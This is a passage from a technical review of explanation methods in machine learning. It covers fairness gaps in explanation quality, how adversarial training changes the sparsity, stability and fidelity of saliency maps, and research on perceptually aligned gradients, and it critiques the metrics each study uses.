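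In two of the four datasets, the models' task was to identify the gender in the sentence, so every female sentence belonged to one class and every male sentence to the other. A gap between the genders in these datasets could equally be a gap between the classes. Dhaini and colleagues trained models from scratch on these balanced data, found that the gaps persisted, and concluded that the explanation methods contribute to them. This rules out biased earlier training as the only cause, but it doesn't separate the effect of gender from that of class. Gaps were less common when gender was not the label. On a fidelity test that fades words instead of deleting them, over 95% of gaps were significant when gender was the label, compared with under 40% for predicting reoffending and under 20% for detecting stereotypes.

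### Bringing the groups' representations together

Zhao, Wang and Derr (2023), in *Fairness and Explainability*, tried to reduce gaps in explanation quality by changing how the model is trained. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The network turns each person's features into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which it makes its prediction.
2. An explanation method identifies the most important feature for each person, and the algorithm sets this feature to zero.
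3. The network computes a second representation from the remaining features.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower a combined loss.

The loss is

prediction loss + λ × [D(h_A, h_B) + D(h′_A, h′_B)]

where h is the original representation, h′ is the one after masking, and D is the distance between groups A and B among people with the same true outcome. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao and colleagues score an explanation by how much accuracy the model loses when its top feature is masked. If the groups have similar representations both before and after masking, they should lose similar amounts of accuracy.

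They measured the remaining gap among the highest-scoring explanations in two ways. The share gap is the difference in the proportion of each group that is in this top set, and the value gap is the difference between the groups' average scores within it. The table shows both gaps, in percentage points, for an ordinary network and for their method.

| Measure | Reoffending | German credit | Portuguese grades | Maths grades |
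|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.5 → 87.2 | 63.3 → 70.0 | 89.6 → 89.8 | 88.6 → 91.0 |
| Demographic parity gap | 6.1 → 1.2 | 39.8 → 7.2 | 2.1 → 1.0 | 2.1 → 4.6 |
| True positive rate gap | 3.2 → 1.1 | 31.4 → 4.6 | 32.4 → 27.7 | 16.9 → 6.2 |
| Explanation share gap | 4.5 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 4.7 | 9.6 → 6.1 |
| Explanation value gap | 2.1 → 2.7 | 8.9 → 12.9 | 4.4 → 4.7 | 4.2 → 4.0 |

Accuracy rose on all four datasets, and ordinary fairness mostly improved. The evidence for the method's intended effect on explanations is much weaker. The share gap shrank on three datasets, but the value gap shrank on only one, and that reduction was much smaller than the variation between runs. Exponentiated gradient, the fairness method from the clinical study, does not use explanations, yet it achieved a smaller share gap than the new method on three of the four datasets.

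The German credit result also resembles the collapse of the infection network. About 70% of people in the dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate and have no demographic parity gap. The new model was also worse at ranking applicants, with its area under the ROC curve falling from 66.8 to 60.9.

More generally, the loss does not reward accurate explanations. If the bank's surrogate agreed with the model on 80% of each group, the gap would be gone, but the explanations would be less accurate for the majority and no more accurate for the minority. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the explanation method with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group.

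*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) combines a similar idea with training on the words that people marked as evidence of hate speech. The method makes it harder to recover the targeted group from the network's representation. For Integrated Gradients, the largest gap between groups in how well explanations agreed with the marked words fell from 0.058 to 0.030, while accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.3%. Most of the reduction in the gap came from hiding the group. As with the medical biographies, explanations that agree with people may still not be faithful to the model.

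### Equal explanations for equal cases

A different approach asks for the explanations themselves to be the same, and not just equally good. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, define fair explanations by conditional invariance. Among people who are identical in every feature relevant to the task, the distribution of explanations must not depend on the group. In symbols, for an explanation E(X), relevant features X_rel and sensitive attribute A,

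P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b)

for every set S of possible explanations, every x, and all groups a and b. The relevant features exclude the sensitive attribute and its proxies, which are features that stand in for it.

The result depends on what counts as a proxy. If postcode counts as a relevant feature in the loan model, the definition compares people with the same income and postcode. The model has no other inputs, so their SHAP explanations are identical and the condition holds. If postcode counts as a proxy, the definition compares people with the same income, whatever their postcode. If their postcode values average 0.25 in one group and −0.25 in the other, the average attribution for postcode differs by 0.5 between the groups. This violates the condition even though every explanation is correct. The bank can meet the condition and keep its explanations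 correct only by changing the model.

Conditional invariance conflicts with fidelity when a feature matters more in one group for a good reason. Suppose a blood test predicts a disease twice as strongly in women as in men because of a real biological difference, and a model has learned this. It adds 2 × the test result to a woman's risk score and 1 × the result to a man's. For a woman and a man who both have a result of 0.5, where 0 is average, the accurate attributions are 1.0 and 0.5. Conditional invariance requires these to be equal because it does not allow sex to count as a relevant feature. A hospital could report 0.75 to both patients, which would be inaccurate for both. It could also retrain the model to use 1.5 for everyone, which would make the explanations equal and accurate but the predictions worse. Dai and colleagues had already warned of a similar conflict over sparsity. If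 a model uses more features for one group, forcing explanations to be equally short may make them less accurate.

Explanations can also satisfy the condition without being true. For example, telling every loan applicant that only income matters would satisfy it, even if the model uses other factors. Popoola and Sheppard present existing measures, including those of Zhao and colleagues, as partial versions of this one principle, but equal quality and equal content are separate goals, since the accurate explanations in the blood test example have equal quality and different content. Conditional invariance is better understood as a test of procedural fairness (whether a model judges people by the same criteria) than of explanation accuracy.

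### Training for equal explanations

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, train a model so that its explanations depend less on which group serves as the baseline. Their method explains each prediction twice with Integrated Gradients, using the average member of the first group as the baseline for one explanation and the average member of the second group for the other. Both averages include only people with the same true outcome. The method rescales the two explanations to the same length, and training penalises the difference between them, along with prediction errors and violations of equalized odds.

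The loan applicant has income 0.3 and postcode 0.2. If the postcode averages of 0.25 and −0.25 hold within each outcome, the applicant's attributions relative to the first group are 0.6 for income and 1 × (0.2 − 0.25) = −0.05 for postcode. Relative to the second group, they are 0.6 for income and 0.45 for postcode. The two explanations differ because they compare the applicant with different groups. Both are accurate, so the difference does not indicate low fidelity.

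The method greatly reduced this difference on all four datasets tested. The F1 score in the table combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Dataset | Explanation difference | F1 score | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 |
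| Census income | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 |
| Bank marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 |

The loss in predictive performance was negligible, though training took many times longer. The COMPAS row is suspect because its F1 score of 0.967 is far above what models usually achieve on these data (Anderson and Visweswaran's models were 74% to 75% accurate before mitigation). One of the input features probably reveals the outcome. Across 140 trained models, the equalized odds gap explained only about 6% of the variation in the explanation difference, so a model can meet the usual fairness criterion and still have a large explanation difference.

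The linear case shows what the penalty does to a model. Without the rescaling, it is the sum over features of

(weight × difference between the group averages)²

For the loan model, the penalty is (2 × 0)² + (1 × 0.5)² = 0.25, and the only way to lower it is to put less weight on postcode. The formula doesn't test whether a feature has a legitimate predictive justification, although the survey describes the penalised features as lacking one. If the second feature were a record of missed payments instead of postcode, and its averages differed by the same amount, the penalty would be the same. Comparing people with the same outcome removes only the differences that the outcome accounts for.

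Popoola and Sheppard did not test whether the explanations became more or less accurate for either group. Running a removal test separately for each group before and after training would show this.

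## Saliency maps of adversarially trained image classifiers

Adversarial training changes a model's explanations, even though its objective doesn't include them. An ordinary network's gradient map looks like noise scattered over the whole picture, while a robust network's map of the same picture is sparser and looks more meaningful to people. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) already treated adversarial training as a way to make models more explainable. But a sparse map can still be unstable or inaccurate. Researchers have tested these properties before and after adversarial training, which most of the fairness studies did not do.

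### How an ℓ∞ attack produces sparse gradients

The ℓ∞ attack on the loan model did damage equal to ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. A deep network's loss is approximately linear near any given image, with the input gradient ∇L in place of the weights, so the worst-case loss is approximately

L(x) + ε × ‖∇L(x)‖₁

Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient.

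A linear model shows why this penalty favours a few large entries over many small ones. Suppose two classes of image differ by 1 in one pixel and by 0.5 in another, and their scores must differ by 1. The weights (1, 0) achieve this, and so do (0.8, 0.4), because 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1. With ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by 0.10 with the first weights and by 0.12 with the second, so training against this attacker puts all the weight on the more informative pixel.

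An ℓ2 attacker with the same budget can move the score by 0.10 if the weights are (1, 0) but only by 0.089 if they are (0.8, 0.4), so the model is more robust to this attacker when it uses both pixels. The sparsity therefore depends on the norm that limits the attacker, and other kinds of robustness may not produce it.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

A neural network's gradient varies from image to image, so the linear argument does not carry over directly. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended it to networks with one hidden layer. They analysed training that minimises

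average loss + average harm + λ × weight decay

Harm is the furthest that an attacker with budget ε can move the network's output in the wrong direction. Weight decay is the usual penalty on large weights.

This objective is close to adversarial training and sometimes identical to it. Suppose the correct output is 0, the network gives 0.20, and the attacker can raise this to 0.35, a harm of 0.15. If the loss is the absolute error, the loss under attack is 0.35, which is exactly the ordinary loss of 0.20 plus the harm. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this equality no longer holds exactly.

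The theorem describes what happens as the training set and the hidden layer grow without limit, while ε and λ shrink to zero in proportion to each other. The budget has to shrink slowly enough. For example, the hidden layer can have as many units as there are training examples, n, with ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which is 0.01 for a million examples. The trained networks (strictly, a subsequence of them) then approach a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. Many classifiers may share that lowest loss, and among these the training selects one that minimises

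average of ‖∇f(x)‖* + α × complexity

where ‖·‖* is the dual norm of the attacker's norm and α is the limit of λ/ε. Complexity is the smallest weight-decay cost at which an infinitely wide network can represent f. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker therefore favours classifiers whose gradients have a small ℓ1 norm.

Lunk and colleagues illustrated this selection with two-dimensional points whose labels were random inside a central square, so no boundary through the square was more accurate than any other. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary there that followed individual training points. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced stretches of boundary parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on only one coordinate. Training against ℓ2 attacks produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

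The theorem applies only to two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It also assumes that training comes very close to the best possible value of the objective, and that the data have positive density throughout the region in question, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Even where the theorem applies, a small average ℓ1 norm does not guarantee sparsity, because gradients that are small everywhere also have a small norm. And since the theorem concerns a budget that shrinks to zero, it does not directly explain why larger budgets give sparser maps in practice.

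### Sparsity in trained networks

Measurements on deeper networks agree with the theory. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and examined versions of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and increased the share of entries close to zero. This happened even with budgets so small that accuracy on ordinary images barely fell.

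Counting small entries is weak evidence by itself, because halving every entry raises the count without changing the pattern. The researchers therefore also used Hoyer sparsity. For a gradient g with d entries, it is

(√d − ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂) ÷ (√d − 1)

The value is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Rescaling the gradient does not change it. In the two-pixel example, the value is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 0.18 for (0.8, 0.4).

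Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In a network with one hidden layer trained to distinguish frogs from ships, sparsity was 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. Weight decay alone left it at about 0.12. The most convincing result is that training ResNet18 against ℓ2 attacks made it more robust without raising its Hoyer sparsity, as the theory predicts.

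The maps are only approximately sparse, since few entries are exactly zero. A sparse, structured map also does not necessarily show evidence for the predicted class. For a photograph of a hummingbird, the robust networks' gradients were also sparse and structured when the researchers computed them for the classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball". A sparse map may also highlight a spurious feature.

### Sparsity and stability on three datasets

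Bhusal and colleagues measured several qualities of the maps in the same networks. They used FMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes). For each dataset, they computed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients for 1,000 test images that every network in the comparison classified correctly.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.9% to 79.9% on FMNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. Accuracy under attack rose to 67.7%, 54.3% and 12.2% respectively, so on ImageNette, a large loss of accuracy brought very little robustness. The table compares the explanations under ordinary and adversarial training. For relative output stability, lower is better.

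| Dataset and explanation | Sparsity (Gini index) | Relative output stability | Removal test (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| FMNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 7.26 → 9.19 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 | 4.25 → 4.48 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
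| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 | 5.56 → 5.60 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

Sparsity rose in all six comparisons, though only slightly on ImageNette, perhaps because that network gained little robustness. Input-side stability improved on all three datasets. Sparsity may account for part of this improvement, because two almost entirely black maps match over most of their area even if their few bright pixels differ.

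### Curvature and stability

Bhusal and colleagues relate stability to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes from one input to the next. They derive a limit on this change for a one-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth function:

1. The gradient is H′(w · x) × w. Its entries always keep the same proportions, and only its overall size varies with the input.
2. Between x and a nearby input x′, the gradient therefore changes by |H′(w · x′) − H′(w · x)| × ‖w‖.
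3. The change in H′ is at most the largest value of |H″| times |w · (x′ − x)|, and |w · (x′ − x)| is at most ‖w‖ × ‖x′ − x‖.

Putting these together gives

change in the gradient ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

For Integrated Gradients with baseline u, the limit is

(max|H′| × ‖w‖ + ½ × max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − u‖) × ‖x′ − x‖

Suppose the bank from the loan example converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, for which max|H″| is about 0.096. The weights (2, 1) give ‖w‖² = 5, so a change of length 0.1 in the applicant's data can change the gradient by at most 0.048. Halving both weights reduces this limit to 0.012. Training that keeps the weights small and the function nearly linear should therefore make explanations more stable.

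The bound is only suggestive for the networks in the experiment. They have many layers, and networks of these types normally use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing smoothly. In addition, the bound limits the absolute change in a map, not the relative change in the output-side measure.

### Why output-side stability appears to worsen

Relative output stability, for which higher values are worse, rose in all six comparisons. For plain gradients, it rose by 19% on FMNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the output barely changes, but the definition of the measure makes this conclusion doubtful.

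Because its denominator is the change in the logits, relative output stability also rises when the logits move less, as they should after adversarial training. Suppose that this training halved their movement on FMNIST. A rise in the ratio from 11.03 to 13.12 would then mean that the explanations changed by about 40% less than before. (This is a simplification, because the measure takes the largest ratio among many nearby inputs.)

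Relative output stability depends even on the overall scale of the logits. Halving all of a network's logits leaves its decisions unchanged. It also halves the strength of every gradient map without changing the pattern, so the relative change in the map stays the same. Because the denominator is also halved, relative output stability doubles. Robust networks are less confident, so the gaps between their logits are probably smaller. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared five ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained networks of the same designs. Average confidence was 0.78 to 0.90 in the ordinary networks and 0.41 to 0.66 in the robust ones.

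The ratio's numerator also suits sparse maps poorly, because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original attribution. A change from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as 100%, while a change from 0.500 to 0.501 counts as 0.2%. Adversarial training creates many near-zero attributions, so tiny changes in them could dominate the score. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, every black pixel has an attribution of exactly 0, so the formula as printed would divide by zero.

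Bhusal and colleagues report only the ratio of the change in the explanations to the change in the logits, so their results don't show whether the explanations changed more or the logits changed less. The better input-side stability suggests that the maps changed less, but that test used random noise rather than worst-case perturbations. Reporting the two changes separately, with every map scaled to the same total, would distinguish these effects. The trade-off between sparsity and output-side stability may therefore be a product of the stability formula.

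### Whether fidelity fell

Most of the evidence shows that adversarial training preserves or improves the fidelity of image classifiers' gradient maps. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. An explanation of an erratic model cannot be both faithful and stable, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes making the model itself robust as a natural way to deal with this conflict. Smoothing only the explanation would hide changes that occur in the model.

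In Bhusal and colleagues' removal test, scores rose in three of the six comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.01 in two. The gain for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, from 0.42 to 0.49, was among the largest. However, the scores are hard to compare because they come from different networks and the researchers do not report what happens when random pixels are missing.

In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) used the gradient of the loss to rank the pixels of CIFAR-10 images and replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels with a constant value. As a control, they trained new networks on the altered images so that the networks could get used to missing pixels. If the ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing the lowest-ranked pixels should reduce it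 less.

The scores generally improved with the strength of the attacks used in training. The one exception was the plain gradient after training against ℓ2 attacks, in the version of the test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels. The networks with more faithful gradients were also less accurate on ordinary images.

Ranking pixels by an ordinary network's gradient can be worse than ranking them at random. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking would give a difference of about 0. For ordinary residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the researchers kept fewer than 40% of the pixels,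 so the pixels with small gradients were more informative. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive and grew with the attack budget.

Both studies rely on retraining, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) object in *EvalAttAI* that the test then measures a different network from the one the map explains. The new network may use pixels that the original ignored. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial images in which they knew what the network used. Each image had two blocks stacked in random order, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 that determined the class and the other with a meaningless pattern. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction.

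The ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues inferred that ordinary gradients "leak", marking places where the evidence appears in other images as well as where it appears in the image being explained. They proved that this can happen in a simplified case with an infinitely wide network, whose gradient is equally large at every position that could contain the evidence.

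The leaking gradient correctly gives the effect of a slight change to the meaningless block, where a digit could have been. It is misleading only when read as an explanation of what produced the prediction, which is what most users want to know. Adversarial training makes the gradient a more faithful explanation by changing the network itself. This improvement does not seem to depend on sparsity alone, because the robust networks in the two-block experiment were trained against ℓ2 attacks, and such training did not make gradients sparser in Lunk and colleagues' tests.

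### Studies that found a loss or no gain

Nourelahi and colleagues found the clearest measured loss when they applied nine explanation methods to 12 ImageNet networks. Two of their tests average the network's confidence as pixels are removed or added. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. Robust networks did better on Deletion but worse on Insertion for every kind of explanation the researchers compared.

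The difference in confidence can produce both results. ResNet50 had an average confidence of 0.89 after ordinary training and 0.56 after adversarial training. Suppose that in both networks the first half of the pixels accounts for all the confidence, which falls or rises in a straight line as these pixels disappear or return. The explanations are then equally good, but the scores are different:

| Test | Ordinary network | Robust network | Apparent winner |
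|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.14 | Robust |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.42 | Ordinary |

Nourelahi and colleagues found that Deletion and Insertion scores both correlate strongly with a network's average confidence. They regard Deletion as biased towards robust networks and Insertion as biased towards ordinary ones. The robust network's worse Insertion score and better Deletion score are therefore poor evidence that fidelity changed. Dividing each curve by the network's confidence in the complete image would remove the difference in this example.

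They also tested whether the maps highlighted the main object in the picture. Robust networks did better with gradient methods, but showed no significant difference with methods that cover parts of the image or use the network's last convolutional layer. These tests assume that the network uses the object, so they don't measure how faithfully the maps show what the network uses. But the results suggest that much of the visible improvement is specific to gradient methods.

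Nielsen and colleagues found no general advantage for robust networks, but they studied Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights, and networks trained with random noise. Neither kind had undergone adversarial training. Their test adds a scaled-down copy of the map to the image in small steps and records how far accuracy falls, assuming that a more faithful map lowers accuracy more. This test would be unsuitable for adversarially trained networks, which learn to withstand small harmful changes and so could score poorly even if their maps are accurate.

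*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that adversarial training can reduce fidelity for data other than images, where robust features often do not match patterns people can recognise. It cites only one study, on engineering applications, and gives no measurements. The experiments on images can't rule out this effect for text or tabular data.

Comparisons between removal tests also need care. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that results depend on the size of the areas removed, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one.

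### Feature-map smoothing

To improve output-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block to the adversarially trained networks. The early layers of an image network produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where simple patterns occur. The block blurs each map A with a small Gaussian filter G, which averages each value with its immediate neighbours. It then recombines the blurred maps with learned weights (a 1×1 convolution) and adds the result to the original:

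output = A + Conv₁ₓ₁(G(A))

Blurring removes abrupt differences between neighbouring positions, which should make the gradient vary more smoothly. Adding the original map back preserves fine detail that the network needs for classification. The researchers placed the block after the network's first convolutional or residual block and otherwise kept the training the same. The table shows the change when smoothing is added to adversarial training.

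| Dataset and explanation | Sparsity (Gini index) | Relative output stability | Removal test (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, gradient | 0.74 → 0.73 | 13.12 → 11.77 | 0.21 → 0.23 |
| FMNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.83 → 0.82 | 9.19 → 8.56 | 0.31 → 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.68 → 0.67 | 2.55 → 2.54 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.71 → 0.71 | 4.48 → 4.36 | 0.49 → 0.49 |
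| ImageNette, gradient | 0.53 → 0.54 | 2.88 → 2.77 | 0.13 → 0.19 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.66 → 0.67 | 5.60 → 5.57 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

Sparsity hardly changed, and input-side stability improved further, most clearly on ImageNette. Relative output stability improved in every row, but by a large amount only on FMNIST, and it remained worse than in the ordinary networks. The change for plain gradients on CIFAR-10, from 2.55 to 2.54, is too small to mean much without figures for the variation between training runs. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper gives 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, a difference larger than most of the improvements.

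Smoothing raised the fidelity of plain gradients on all three datasets but lowered the fidelity of Integrated Gradients on FMNIST and ImageNette. Smoothing had little effect on accuracy except on ImageNette, where accuracy on unaltered images fell from 70.8% to 66.6%.

Further tests make the mechanism uncertain. When Bhusal and colleagues moved the block to later positions in the CIFAR-10 network, relative output stability was 0.23 or 0.24 above the ordinary network's value, compared with 0.22 above without any smoothing, so smoothing in those positions did not help. Replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter gave the best result for plain gradients on FMNIST (10.01) but the worst for Integrated Gradients (11.94). The block also adds learned weights to the network, and the study did not test a version with these weights but no filter, which would show whether the blurring matters.

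Robust networks with and without smoothing have similar accuracy under attack, so comparing them is probably fairer than comparing ordinary and robust networks. But the block could still have changed the scale of the logits, and the ratio does not show whether it did.

### What 65 people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps of 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10, with one map from each of the three networks, in random order and without being told which network produced each map. The students rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and that it led them to trust the classification.

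| Average rating | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training. Smoothing added 0.34 to the sufficiency rating but only 0.06 to trust. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the map from the adversarially trained network without smoothing, and 15% chose the ordinary network's map. They often described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete.

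These ratings reflect whether a map looked like a sensible reason for the classification, not whether it was faithful to the network, because the students had no information about which pixels the networks used. The students also trusted the adversarially trained networks more, although adversarial training had reduced accuracy on unaltered images by about 10 points on both datasets. The study did not test whether the maps helped students decide when to trust a network, since it did not ask them to distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

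A method can produce convincing maps that have little to do with the model. Kim and colleagues give the example of Guided Backprop, which produces sharp maps by partly reconstructing the input image, regardless of the network's decision. These students might well have rated its maps highly too.

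## Whether human-readable gradients and robustness produce each other

Researchers call input gradients "perceptually aligned" when they look meaningful to people. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues first reported such gradients in adversarially trained networks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), using handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and ImageNet animals. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features without any processing beyond scaling and clipping.

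The researchers also followed the gradient much further than an attacker is normally allowed to. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.314, then allowed changes of up to 4.7. The result looked like the original photograph with added noise when the network was ordinary, but often looked like a picture of a different class when the network was robust. Later researchers adopted this as the usual test for aligned gradients because they had no agreed way to measure alignment.

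Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes a network's vision more like a human's because it teaches the network to ignore changes that people also ignore. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the network could still respond to many other things that people don't notice.

If robustness in general makes gradients human-readable, other ways of making a network robust should have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* using randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's predictions. The averaging makes it possible to guarantee that no ℓ2 change below a certain size will alter the prediction. When they changed images along the smoothed network's gradient towards a chosen class, the images came to resemble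 that class, though often without overall coherence (one solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes). Increasing the noise changed the result from scattered fragments to a single object.

This result supports the general explanation, but some of the improvement could come from averaging, which makes gradient maps less grainy. The gradient of a smoothed network is the average of the original network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SmoothGrad makes its maps the same way.

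### Images as a small part of pixel space

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) explain why robust models often have human-readable gradients. Their explanation relies on the fact that most arrangements of pixels look like static, while real photographs occupy a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.

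Suppose that images have only two pixels and that in every real image the second is twice as bright as the first, so the real images lie on a line. Classifiers with weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both give the image (x, 2x) a score of 5x, so they are equally accurate on real images. But only the first classifier's gradient, (1, 2), points along the line and looks like a real image. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε can move the first classifier's score by √5 × ε ≈ 2.24ε and the second's by 5ε, so the attacker needs more than twice the budget to move the first score by the same amount.

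The general argument has four steps:

1. Any small change to an image has a part that stays on the manifold and a part that leaves it. The gradient has the same two parts.
2. If the change is random noise with variance σ² in each pixel, the model's output changes by σ²‖∇f‖² on average, after squaring. Noise that only leaves the manifold changes it by σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold.
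3. The off-manifold share of the model's sensitivity is therefore ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖², which is also the share of the squared gradient that points off the manifold.
4. If this share is small, the gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold, so it resembles the difference between two real images.

For the weights (1, 2), the share is 0. For (5, 0), the off-manifold part is (4, −2), so the share is 20/25 = 0.8. Srinivas and colleagues call a model "off-manifold robust" when this share is small. They prove that off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are equivalent when the noise is very small. Their theorem doesn't explain why robust training should produce either.

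Srinivas and colleagues offer a separate argument for this. A penalty on the size of the gradient applies equally in all directions, but the classification loss depends only on real images. Reducing the gradient along the manifold therefore makes the classes harder to separate, while reducing it in other directions doesn't affect the loss. In the two-pixel example, the penalty changes the gradient from (5, 0) to (1, 2) without changing the score of any real image. The argument is exact for linear models whose data lie in a flat subspace, but they acknowledge that it remains a hypothesis for deep networks.

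A gradient can lie along the manifold and still highlight something irrelevant to the class, such as the sofa a cat is sitting on, because changing the sofa still gives a realistic photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of it. They prove that the best possible classifier has no gradient on the distractor, and propose that gradients look meaningful exactly when they lie along the signal. A background that correlates with the class counts as signal under this definition, so a gradient that lies along the signal may well highlight it.

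### Tests of the explanation, and too much robustness

To test the explanation, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and ℓ2 adversarial training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They added noise along the manifold or away from it and measured how much the output changed.

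They judged alignment by comparing each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. Such a model estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They scored each comparison with a standard measure of visual similarity that matches human judgement fairly well.

As training put more weight on robustness, the networks went through three stages:

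| Stage | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | High | High | Noisy |
| "Bayes-aligned" robustness | Low | High | Still good | Most image-like |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Low | Falls steeply | Less image-like again |

The pattern was similar across the training methods, and alignment also fell at very high robustness on a small-image version of ImageNet. So more robustness does not always mean more readable gradients. If a network no longer responds to the differences between real cats and dogs, its gradient can reveal little about them. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that training should not aim for more robustness than the best possible classifier has.

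The tests support the claim about the manifold better than the claim about the signal. The diffusion model's direction covers the whole photograph, including the background, so similarity to it can't show that a gradient picks out the object. The evidence for that comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added a distracting letter "A" to handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. Shah and colleagues' two-block images, which inspired this test, gave a similar result.

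### Training for aligned gradients directly

If readable gradients are only a by-product of robustness, producing them some other way should not make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this. Their training uses only unaltered images and minimises

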